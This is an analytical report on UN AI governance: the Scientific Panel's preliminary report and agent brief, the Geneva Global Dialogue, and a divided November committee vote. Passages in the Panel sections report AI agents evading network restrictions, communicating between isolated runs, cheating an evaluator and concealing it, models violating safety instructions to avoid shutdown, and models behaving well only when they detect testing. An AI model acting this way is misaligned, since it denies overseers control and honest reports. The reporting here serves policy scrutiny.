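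The complaint about the selection is more serious. UN officials reduced 2,600 candidates to 40, and states then voted on those 40 without a list of alternatives. An outsider cannot work out from the published criteria why one good computer scientist was chosen over another.

The timing of the American objection is odd, though. The Assembly created the Panel in August 2025 without a vote. The United States was willing to oppose a text alone at that meeting, since it cast the only vote against another one, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It apparently could accept the plan for the Panel but objected once the Panel had members.

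### What the preliminary report found

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. The members had met in person for three days and online more than 60 times. They describe the text as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse on every point, and their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning not unanimous.

The report covers seven domains:

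1. **AI science:** AI systems are moving from recognising patterns to reasoning and acting, and tests and rules are not keeping up.
2. **Science, health, education and agriculture:** Tools built for a single task bring measurable benefits, but mainly where people have the training and infrastructure to use them.
3. **The economy:** Productivity gains require investment in skills, data and new ways of working, and nobody knows who will receive most of the benefit.
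4. **Security, systems and the environment:** AI agents make many more kinds of attack possible, and AI uses growing amounts of energy and water.
5. **Human rights, information and democracy:** In experiments, false claims by AI systems persuaded people as well as true ones did.
6. **Culture, autonomy and child safety:** People use chatbots as companions and therapists well ahead of the evidence that this is safe.
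7. **Management and governance:** More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but few measure whether they work.

Some of the most useful findings are fairly narrow. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved performance on mathematics practice problems by 48 percent, and a tutoring version that gave hints improved it by 127 percent. In a later test without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than students who had never had a chatbot, while the tutoring version largely avoided this problem. An education ministry could use this result when buying software, whatever its view on superintelligence.

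The Panel's figures on capabilities show very fast progress on several tests:

| Test | What it measures | Earlier best score | Best score in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI | 8% | 45%, 16 months later |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions at PhD level | 36% in 2023 | Around 95% |
| FrontierMath | Mathematical reasoning | 19% in January 2025 | 88% in 2026 |
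| CyberGym | Reproducing known software flaws | 22.6% a year earlier | 83.1% in 2026 |

The Panel also cites a study which found that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. By November, METR estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The Panel had promised to keep updating its report during the year, and the newer estimate is a good example of why it needs to.

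High scores can mislead. A model may have seen the answers during training, which makes it look better than it is. Once several models score close to 100 percent, the test can no longer distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass but could still be dangerous. The Panel describes laboratory cases in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid shutdown.

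These problems are worse because companies know much more about their models than outsiders do. The companies largely design the safety tests for their own products. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess to a common standard. It thinks outside testers would need deeper access, in some cases to a model's internal calculations, which could help show whether the model is being honest.

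In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden complain that the Panel warns about companies assessing themselves but relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. This criticism is only partly fair to the main figures, since neither METR nor Epoch AI, the research group behind several of the benchmark figures, builds advanced models. It is fairer to the report's account of AI and cybersecurity, where much of the evidence about Anthropic's Mythos model comes from Anthropic. The Panel could hardly have ignored that evidence, but it could have marked which findings outsiders had checked.

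#### Unequal access

In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. Companies and other private organisations produced 91 percent of these models. For several steps in making AI chips, a single supplier has at least 80 percent of the world market. The Panel also cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, that take no part in the main discussions on AI governance.

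The Panel defines the AI divide as more than a lack of access. Even if all its citizens can use a chatbot, a country may not be able to test it, adapt it to local needs or keep it running if a foreign company withdraws it. Language is part of the problem because developers train and optimise their models for only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, patients have been told through machine translation that they received "intravenous insecticides" instead of antibiotics. Researchers in rich countries are unlikely to come across this mistake, which is a good practical reason for the Panel to have members from many regions.

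#### Catastrophic harm and the evidence dilemma

The Panel writes that the gap between what AI systems can do and how well people can manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". According to its report, this could happen if people use AI for attacks or lose control of highly autonomous systems. In a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or because of malicious users.

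Science cannot guarantee that a bridge will stand either, but engineers can estimate how rarely it will fail and show their calculations. Nobody can do this for an advanced AI agent, and the laboratory cases give a specific reason for concern. Governments can therefore learn more from the finding than that the future is uncertain. But they cannot learn how worried to be, because the lack of a guarantee is not a probability.

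The Panel is less careful in one passage, where it writes that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as systems get more freedom to act. It gives no reference, estimate or dissenting view for this claim. Elsewhere it reports disagreement well. On jobs, for example, it puts a 15 percent relative decline among young Americans in exposed occupations next to Danish data showing almost no effect. Tucker and colleagues say the Panel smooths over disagreement, which seems true of the passage on control but not of its discussion of economics.

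The uncertainty leads to what the Panel calls an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Acting early has drawbacks too. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Waiting does the most harm when a mistake cannot be undone. For example, nobody can take back a powerful model once its developer has released it for anyone to download.

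This suggests that the harder a decision is for a government to reverse, the stronger the case for it should be. Collecting incident reports is cheap and easy to stop, and it produces the missing evidence, so it makes sense even if the risks turn out to be small. A ban on a whole type of model needs a stronger case. The Panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and describes better tests, monitoring after release and incident databases as ways to reduce it. It does not say how much evidence is enough, and its mandate probably would not allow it to.

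#### A dispute about the definition of AI

The Panel describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026) objects in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that this description leaves out the people who design and train the systems. He traces a similar shift in official definitions since 2019 and thinks the Panel's attempt to be neutral was itself political, because governments will copy its language.

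The report does cover the companies' role, with figures on their market power, and Salvaggio himself quotes a passage in which the Panel blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions. But lawmakers are more likely to copy a definition than a chart about market shares, and the Panel could easily have added the words "that people design and train" to its definition.

### The brief on AI agents

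*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, appeared on 21 September 2026. It covers the attack on Hugging Face and related events at OpenAI between May and July, in which AI agents acted without a human directing the individual steps. During training and testing, the agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of both companies' systems.

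The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt an autonomous AI system. In the Panel's press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. A goal is misaligned if it conflicts with what people intended, as when an agent that is supposed to solve a security exercise instead tries to get a high score by any means.

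Bengio says all three conditions were present in this incident. People stopped the agents, so it was not a lasting loss of control. But the Panel argues that stopping them does not show that people could stop more capable agents, which may be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do. The Panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

The Panel sees two lessons, which call for different remedies. The first is that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, which a company can fix with known methods. The second, more worrying lesson is that current training can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. Better network security would limit the damage such agents could do but would not change how they behave. The press release goes further, declaring that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".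 That is a lot to conclude from one incident, even with other research supporting it.

The Panel reviews options from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity but recommends none, as its mandate requires. These options include incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards, so that one failure is not enough to cause an accident. Qinghua Lu, a Panel member from Australia, warns that such practices may not be enough as agents become harder to monitor.

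In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026), three of the Umeå researchers, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, reject the Panel's framing of the agents' behavior as misalignment. They argue that OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules poorly, so the agents did what their developer had built them to do. In their view, calling this misalignment shifts the blame from the company to the model. They also object to describing agents as if they had human motives, as the Panel does when it compares agents' written reasoning to motivated reasoning in people. They would rather hold companies liable under existing law.

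The two explanations are compatible, since a company can be careless and its agents can also behave in ways that nobody there wanted. A court would need to understand both to decide whether the company took reasonable care. The Panel discusses liability, but notes that it is difficult to prove what caused the harm and that losses may be too large for any one company to pay. Liability works well for a breach that costs 10 million dollars, but less well for a disaster that bankrupts the company long before it has paid for the damage.

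Human words like "goal" and "cheat" are useful for describing AI agents, because someone who expects an agent to look for ways around a restriction will design a better test, whether or not the agent has anything like a human mind. The objection to such language is still reasonable as a warning, and the Panel itself writes that these words are shorthand for observable behaviour.

The brief came out about two months after the events it describes. The Panel could work that fast because OpenAI and Hugging Face had published accounts and METR had already investigated. If the companies had kept quiet, the Panel would have had no power to find out what happened.

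### The climate panel and the International AI Safety Report

The usual model for a scientific panel at the UN is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Governments help choose its questions and comment on drafts, while scientists assess the evidence and write the chapters. Government delegates then meet with the scientists to approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This process is slow, and governments can get inconvenient sentences softened, but they can't easily dismiss findings they have approved.

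The International AI Safety Report offers a different model. The British government organised it after a 2023 summit on AI safety. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which Bengio chaired and published in February (Bengio, 2026). More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel, which gave technical feedback but did not endorse any policy. At a session that month, Bengio said the rapid rise of AI agents was a notable change since the previous edition, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers* (2026).

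| | The Panel | Climate panel | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 40 members, with UN drafting support | Hundreds of scientists | More than 100 experts under one chair |
| Role of governments | Appoint the members and hear updates, but do not approve the text | Help set questions, review drafts and approve summaries line by line | Nominate advisers who give technical feedback |
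| Speed | One report a year, with briefs in between | Six to seven years per cycle | About one report a year |
| Access to unreleased models | No right to it | Not applicable | No right to it |

The last row matters because a panel on AI could copy every procedure of the climate panel and still know only what developers and a few invited testers decide to publish. Climate scientists can launch satellites, drill ice cores and measure the temperature of the sea, and an oil company cannot stop them. But a company that trains an AI model can keep the model private, along with the records of how it behaved.

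The two AI reports also agree partly because they share people and sources. Bengio leads both, and the Panel cites the International AI Safety Report for the evidence dilemma and for its claim about companies' control over safety tests. A warning that appears in both reports therefore doesn't count as two independent confirmations. The Panel adds a wider scope, which includes benefits and effects in poorer countries, and appointment by the General Assembly.

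### Can the Panel be both scientific and political?

Oweke argues that a body like the Panel has to involve governments while staying independent enough to publish findings that embarrass them. Governments take a report more seriously if it answers their questions and reflects their circumstances, and they may ignore one they had no part in. But if they interfere too much, the report loses credibility with scientists.

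The climate panel manages this with elaborate rules, which its member governments adopt in a plenary, but the AI Panel has almost none. States could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution and left the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to work out how to select evidence, review drafts and settle disagreements. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some administrative role and more say in nominations, while richer countries firmly opposed giving governments any way to influence the Panel. Oweke negotiated for the developing countries, which may affect his view, but he does not argue that the Panel should simply copy the climate panel.

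Line-by-line approval would probably have been a mistake for AI. Governments would have negotiated a summary for months, and by then companies would have replaced the models it described. Climate summaries have also become harder to approve as the subject has grown more political. Line-by-line approval would not have won over the United States, which opposed even the appointment of the panel's members, and an American delegate who could block sentences might have removed the ones about market concentration.

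Governments could safely do more to choose the questions, however. The Assembly's sessions with the Panel already let them ask, for instance, what is known about AI and farming in dry regions, while leaving the answer to the experts. Oweke also argues convincingly for proper rules, noting that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The brief on AI agents, which makes the Panel's most alarming claims so far, came out in an "advance unedited" version. Quick publication was useful, but readers should know who checked the text before it appeared and what would lead the Panel to correct it.

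### The dispute over conflicts of interest

Four days after the brief came out, Ahmed (2026) alleged in the British investigative newspaper Byline Times that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assesses, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The article is headlined *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*.

A conflict of interest gives somebody a reason to be biased, whether or not they are, so acknowledging one does not mean admitting that money changed a finding. The Panel's output shows little sign of favouring OpenAI, since its first brief was about a serious failure there and blamed neglected security practices. Critics could answer that a donor with a stake in AI companies might prefer the Panel to discuss mysterious machine behaviour rather than corporate liability, which is roughly what Tucker and colleagues accuse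 it of doing. Neither argument is conclusive, because people can read a motive into almost any emphasis.

It would help if outsiders could see the interests for themselves. Tucker and colleagues noted in July that the Panel had named its donors but had not published the amounts, any conditions or individual members' declarations of interest. They said this was not evidence of capture. Germany, for example, is a donor and one of three countries with two members. This is most likely a coincidence, and publishing the details would make that easier to believe.

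Other scientific bodies handle conflicts of interest in different ways. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The climate panel keeps individual declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the AI Panel to combine published declarations with such a committee, rules for when members must step aside, and pooled funding that no donor can tie to a particular report. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel. Tech Policy Press, which published their criticism, has disclosed that it received money from the Omidyar Network.

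The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a stricter approach, with a main committee of experts who have no direct ties to industry or government. Each working group could include up to three specialists with industry ties, and companies would otherwise advise through a separate council. This would have kept company employees off the main committee while still using their knowledge, which is hard to replace because companies have far more experience with advanced models than universities do.

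Conflicts of interest can also come from sources other than company money. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) describes how Bengio chaired the British-backed safety report, joined the advisory board of a British research programme and leads a project that the programme funds. In April 2025 the British government also announced a 720,000-pound contract, without competition, for Mila, the research institute Bengio founded. The first reason it gave was Bengio's role as chair of the report.

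Kahl objects that nobody seems to have checked how these roles fit together, but does not claim that any of them was improper by itself. Governments understandably keep turning to the same few people, because not many researchers have both Bengio's reputation and a willingness to attend UN meetings. But this means that one person's views on AI risk can reach governments through several official channels at once. The Panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, and the members could publish their declarations before then without asking the Assembly for permission or money.

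## A dialogue of all member states

The Panel presents its yearly report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where ministers and diplomats discuss AI with one another and with companies, researchers and campaigners. They don't have to agree on anything, because a dialogue is only an exchange of views, after which someone may summarize what they heard. In a negotiation, states work on a text until enough of them accept its wording. A treaty conference is a negotiation over binding law, which applies only to states that later ratify the treaty, or formally agree to be bound by it.

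Negotiations on the resolution that created the Dialogue began in January 2025 and went through at least four revised drafts. A conference in Rome adopted the treaty for the International Criminal Court in 1998, with 120 states voting for it and seven against. The court could start work only in 2002, after 60 states had ratified the treaty. The United States and China opposed it and never joined. If they also stayed out of a treaty on advanced AI, it would cover very few of the companies that build such systems.

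A government risks little more than criticism by attending a dialogue, whereas at a treaty conference it may come under pressure to accept limits on its own companies. A dialogue is therefore a good way to bring rivals together, but it is unlikely to get them to make major sacrifices.

States also considered negotiating a resolution on AI governance. Under the third revised draft, the President of the General Assembly would have appointed diplomats to steer the consultations. Negotiators removed this in the fourth draft, of 17 July 2025, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. They kept a smaller step for 2027, when the chairs of the second Dialogue must consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The second meeting, unlike the first, therefore has a small negotiation attached.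 Nobody has defined a common understanding, but it presumably carries less weight than a resolution, which is itself non-binding.

### How the Dialogue works

The President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs for each meeting, one from a developing country and one from a developed one. For 2026 they were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The Co-Chairs choose the main topics and draft a summary afterwards. Member states do not vote on the summary, so a government that objects to a sentence can say it is the Co-Chairs' opinion.

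In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly gave the Dialogue two general aims, to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's targets for 2030) and to close digital divides. It also listed seven subjects, which the UN grouped into four themes. The times below come from the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

| Theme | Subjects from the resolution | Time in Geneva |
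|---|---|---|
| Opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects | 2 hours |
| AI divides | Skills, access and computing power in poorer countries; open-source software, data and models | 2 hours |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Development of safe systems; compatibility between different countries' rules | 3 hours |
| Human rights | Respect for rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight | 3 hours |

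According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, companies, universities and civil society groups could attend with accreditation, but nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity. Senior representatives of these organizations could apply to co-chair a thematic discussion, as could ministers and heads of government. The organizations will have a smaller part in the common understandings, which governments will agree among themselves after taking other contributions into account.

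The Digital Office, ITU, UNESCO and the Secretary-General's office share the secretariat. ITU and UNESCO coordinated it for the first meeting.

The organisers began consultations in January 2026 and received more than 1,500 written submissions. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, institutions and equipment, while most other groups put safety first. Submissions were voluntary, so the ranking is not a poll, but the difference is plausible. Most governments have no company in their country that builds advanced AI, and many have hospitals and schools that cannot afford good AI tools. A health minister in such a country can do something about the lack of tools but very little about the lack of a company that builds advanced AI.

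### Two days in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and representatives of more than 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Other counts range from 2,200 in the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) to over 4,200 in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Perhaps some counted registrations and others counted people in the hall. The UN also gives 163 countries, so at least 30 of its members sent no delegation, although the forum was designed to include all of them.

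The first morning began with an opening ceremony and an hour on the Panel's preliminary report. Governments then had two hours for general statements, and another hour and a half on the second afternoon. If all 163 delegations had shared this time equally, each would have had about 77 seconds. In January, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) had warned against spending the two days on scripted national statements. The organisers partly avoided this by giving most of the remaining time to the four themes and to a closing exchange called the "Dialogue of Dialogues". Even in the thematic sessions, though, governments and other participants spoke from a list they had joined in advance.

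Two themes ran at the same time each day, so a country with a single delegate could hear the discussion of safety or the one on human rights, but not both. The next organisers could easily fix this small flaw, which mostly affects the countries that the Dialogue is supposed to help.

Guterres opened the meeting by proposing a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. He also repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, which fall outside the Dialogue's mandate. The United States took part at working level. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, emphasised adoption and economic growth. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, an attendee's account from the G20 Interfaith Forum,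 reports that she also wanted industry as a full partner, since companies often understand AI development better than governments do. The EU's representative, Roberto Viola, warned against a race to the bottom and asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline.

Strickland is right that companies know more, and the Panel had said much the same in its report. Governments could use that to justify either letting companies help write the standards or making them share what they know. The Dialogue had no procedure for choosing between the two.

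### What the Co-Chairs heard

López and Tammsaar found four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

1. AI holds great promise for development and innovation, provided that people weigh the risks and that countries build capacity and do not just gain access.
2. Gaps in connectivity, computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
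3. Everyone involved must consider human rights, and in particular the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

No delegation is likely to object to any of these. The second is the most specific because it identifies what poorer countries lack, but it leaves open who should pay for it. "Convergence" also describes the Co-Chairs' impression, and no government committed to anything by attending.

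The disagreements are easier to find in the submissions and speeches. Governments and most other participants ranked safety and capacity differently, and the American and European speakers differed over how much to worry about competition between developers. Civil society groups wanted the summary to call for bans or moratoria on some uses of AI. Their list, in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), includes biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and systems that meaningfully help people build biological or nuclear weapons. None of these bans is among the four areas of convergence. The list also includes AI systems that use lethal force, which the Dialogue could hardly have taken up because it is limited to civilian AI.

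Advanced AI was a small part of the dialogue. The four areas of convergence concern access, skills, infrastructure, rights and cooperation. They do not mention tests before a model's release, AI agents or loss of control, although the Panel had presented findings on these subjects on the first morning. Safety took up three of the ten hours of thematic discussion, and that session also had to cover how to make different countries' rules compatible. However, the session's transcript, United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, includes Guterres's call for common baselines for frontier systems and for methods to verify them, so that outsiders could check whether developers keep their promises.

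The emphasis follows partly from the mandate, since the General Assembly made development the Dialogue's overall purpose. Capacity and safety also overlap more than the four themes suggest. eTrade for all reports that Urvashi Aneja, who founded the Digital Futures Lab, a research studio in Goa, told one session that a lack of "oversight capacity" was among the least discussed AI divides. For example, if a health ministry wants to buy a system that reads X-rays but nobody on its staff can test it on local patients, the ministry has to rely on the seller's claims. Training a few people to run such tests builds capacity and makes patients safer. Those staff would still learn little about an unreleased general-purpose model in California, because they would not have the model to test.

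### Who belongs in the room

The main argument for a universal forum is that most states were left out of the earlier ones. The Panel's figure of 118 absent countries comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, which compared seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that only seven states belonged to all of them. ITU similarly argues that the countries most exposed to AI have had the least say in how others govern it.

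This is convincing as a complaint about fairness. Including everyone is less certain to improve policy on advanced AI, since most of the 118 have no influence over the companies that build it. But they do have information and purchasing power. An attack by an AI agent may first hit a bank or a power company in a country with weak defences, and other countries would benefit from hearing about it quickly. If a hundred governments refused to buy AI systems from developers that hide their test results, some of those developers would probably publish the results.

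Tanner and colleagues summarise a 23 July discussion of the summer's meetings without naming the speakers. Participants had mixed views. Several considered the Geneva meeting a modest success, and more than one thought it gave governments of poorer countries their first real chance to shape global AI governance. Others found it abstract. One speaker thought the UN could be useful mainly as the conductor of an orchestra, coordinating institutions that already exist. This is a realistic ambition, but participation would be voluntary, and some of the largest actors in AI may not want to take part.

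The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors, published two sets of reactions. In the read-out report, five civil society coalitions praised the Co-Chairs but complained that they had few opportunities to talk directly with governments. They also thought women and Indigenous peoples had too small a part in the discussions, and asked the organisers to help people from poorer countries get visas. They wanted the organisers to confirm speakers once they were on the list and to stop changing panels less than two weeks before the event, which suggests that the preparations were rushed. Participants at the Global Network Initiative's own session in Geneva asked for more transparency about how the organisers set the agenda and used the submissions.

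Better organisation would meet most of these complaints, but it would do less about the criticism in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* by Aneja and Gupta (2026) of the Digital Futures Lab. They credit the consultations with bringing in new voices, as more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. But they think the Dialogue was based on the assumption that more access to AI is good, and did not address who profits from it or whether AI works in development projects at all. They also think the participants rarely named the companies and governments responsible for the harms they discussed, and that the UN has no way to turn the discussion into obligations.

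The first criticism is partly a disagreement with governments, which themselves put capacity-building first. It still has some merit, because a ministry can waste a lot of money on an AI system that does not work in the local language. The second seems right about the four areas of convergence, which name no company or country. Such omissions are probably unavoidable when two ambassadors write a summary for everybody. Aneja and Gupta also call the United States absent. That is too strong, since Strickland spoke, although a science adviser can't commit the American government to much.

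Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to build expectations for companies and governments, including mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines. But the states that could give it the power to enforce these removed even the consultations on a resolution. Aneja and Gupta also want the Dialogue to supply tools that governments can use on their own authority, such as standard purchasing conditions and incident-reporting forms. This is more practical, because a regulator in Ghana could adopt them immediately, without waiting for the United States or China.

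### A divided vote in November

In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, where all member states discuss economic and financial questions, voted on a Russian draft on AI governance. The text would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI in development. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI described it as a resolution to support the functioning of the Panel and the Dialogue. The Russian newspaper Kommersant named Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as the co-sponsors. It also quoted a passage from the draft on protecting human rights throughout an AI system's life, which is very close to what the Co-Chairs had heard in Geneva.

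The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on the UN's press release. Kommersant reports 42 abstentions, but the UN's own count is more likely to be right. More states voted against the draft or abstained than voted for it, and it passed because abstentions do not count.

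Russia said the draft created no duplicate processes. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western states of using tricks to delay important decisions, and said the draft's supporters wanted to build their digital future without a few countries and corporations dictating to them. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy, probably the review of the Global Digital Compact, before states had discussed the substance. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

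Mexico voted for the draft but asked states to respect the mandates that the General Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. Under resolution 79/325, help with travel depends on voluntary contributions. Zambia's objection is perhaps the most useful, because donors could fix the problem by May.

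The General Assembly plenary still has to vote on the draft. Kommersant expected the vote in December, and there was no sign of one by 5 December. The same states sit in the committee and the plenary, so the text will probably pass.

Recorded votes were common in the committee, so holding one on the AI draft means little in itself. The committee took recorded votes on 12 of the 13 texts in that batch, and on nine of the 12 drafts in another batch on 24 November, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026). Usually few states voted no. A text on sand and dust storms passed by 179 votes to three and one on trade by 134 to three, and the United States voted no both times. The AI draft was different because the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, Norway and Switzerland also opposed it.

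Their votes are weak evidence that states have turned against the Panel or the Dialogue, because none of the reported objections was to either body. Russia's sponsorship may also have affected the votes, because Western governments have been wary of Russian drafts since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. When the United States voted against the Panel's members in February, only Paraguay joined it.

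The vote mainly shows how easily agreement breaks down. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created both bodies without a vote, and 15 months later its members split over a text that mostly offered to support those bodies. At the UN, consensus means that no state objects strongly enough to ask for a vote, so governments can join one without much enthusiasm and a single delegation can end it. The common understandings planned for 2027 will face this risk because governments are supposed to agree on them, whereas nobody had to accept the wording of the Co-Chairs' Summary.

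A majority vote would not help much on advanced AI. Suppose 79 states voted for a sentence saying that developers should let outsiders test their most capable models before release, and the 57 that opposed the Russian draft voted against it. The sentence would pass without the support of the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, and those developers could ignore it. Under consensus, the United States could have the sentence removed before adoption. Either way, testing depends on whether the few governments with authority over these companies want it. Consensus works better on subjects where many governments can act on their own, such as training regulators or using the same form to report incidents.

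### The second meeting

The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, back-to-back with a UN forum on science and technology for development. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the President of the General Assembly appointed the new Co-Chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea, on 16 October 2026. The Panel will present its next annual report at the Dialogue, and participants will have its September brief on AI agents.

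Williams and Cha must also lead the consultations on common understandings. The resolution sets no date for the consultations, but their result is meant to inform the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact at the session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly may also decide during that review whether to hold a third Dialogue.

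## Where international coordination on advanced AI is missing

Suppose an AI agent built in California breaks into a hospital's computers in Kenya. The Dialogue and the Panel might discuss the case months later, but nobody has the job of warning the Kenyan government on the day of the break-in. Giving that warning is an example of a coordination gap, a task that needs several states to act together but that no existing arrangement assigns to anyone.

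A missing national law is not a coordination gap. If a country does not require developers to test their models, its parliament can change that without asking anyone abroad. Some disagreements between countries aren't coordination gaps either. China wants the United States to lift its restrictions on advanced chips and the United States refuses, but the decision is clearly Washington's. In the hospital case there is little disagreement, since almost every government would like to receive the warning, but governments haven't settled who should send it, to whom and how quickly.

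These problems often occur together. American officials cannot pass on a warning that the company never gave them, and states may leave a task unassigned because they disagree about it. The remedies still differ, and some coordination gaps need little more than a list of phone numbers and an agreed form, which are much easier to get than a treaty.

### The Advisory Body's three gaps

The Advisory Body used the word "gap" more broadly in its final report of 2024, and found three of them in how the world governs AI:

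- Representation: many countries take no part in the discussions.
- Coordination: separate initiatives may produce incompatible rules, and no UN organisation deals with AI comprehensively.
- Implementation: governments and companies make commitments but often do not act on them.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI examined a sample of seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries had joined none of them. The sample included the OECD and G20 AI principles and the declarations from two AI summits. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven. The 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but none of the 29 Western states.

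The count somewhat overstates the problem because the sample left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. It also measures membership rather than influence. China had not joined all seven initiatives, but few people would say it lacked a voice on AI.

Representation has improved the most since then. Delegations from 163 countries came to the Dialogue in July 2026, and the Panel's members come from 37 countries. Progress on coordination is mixed. The UN has set up the Digital Office, but ITU has added a commission that overlaps with other bodies. Implementation has barely improved. The capacity network only started in July, and it is unclear whether anyone has paid into the global fund.

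### Institutions outside the UN

The state institutes that test AI models formed an international network in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Australia, but not China. In late 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They compare their test methods and run joint exercises, but the network cannot make a developer hand over a model.

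The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Their most concrete result for advanced AI came in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Governments said they would work on shared risk thresholds in time for the Paris summit. That summit, in February 2025, produced none, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its general declaration.

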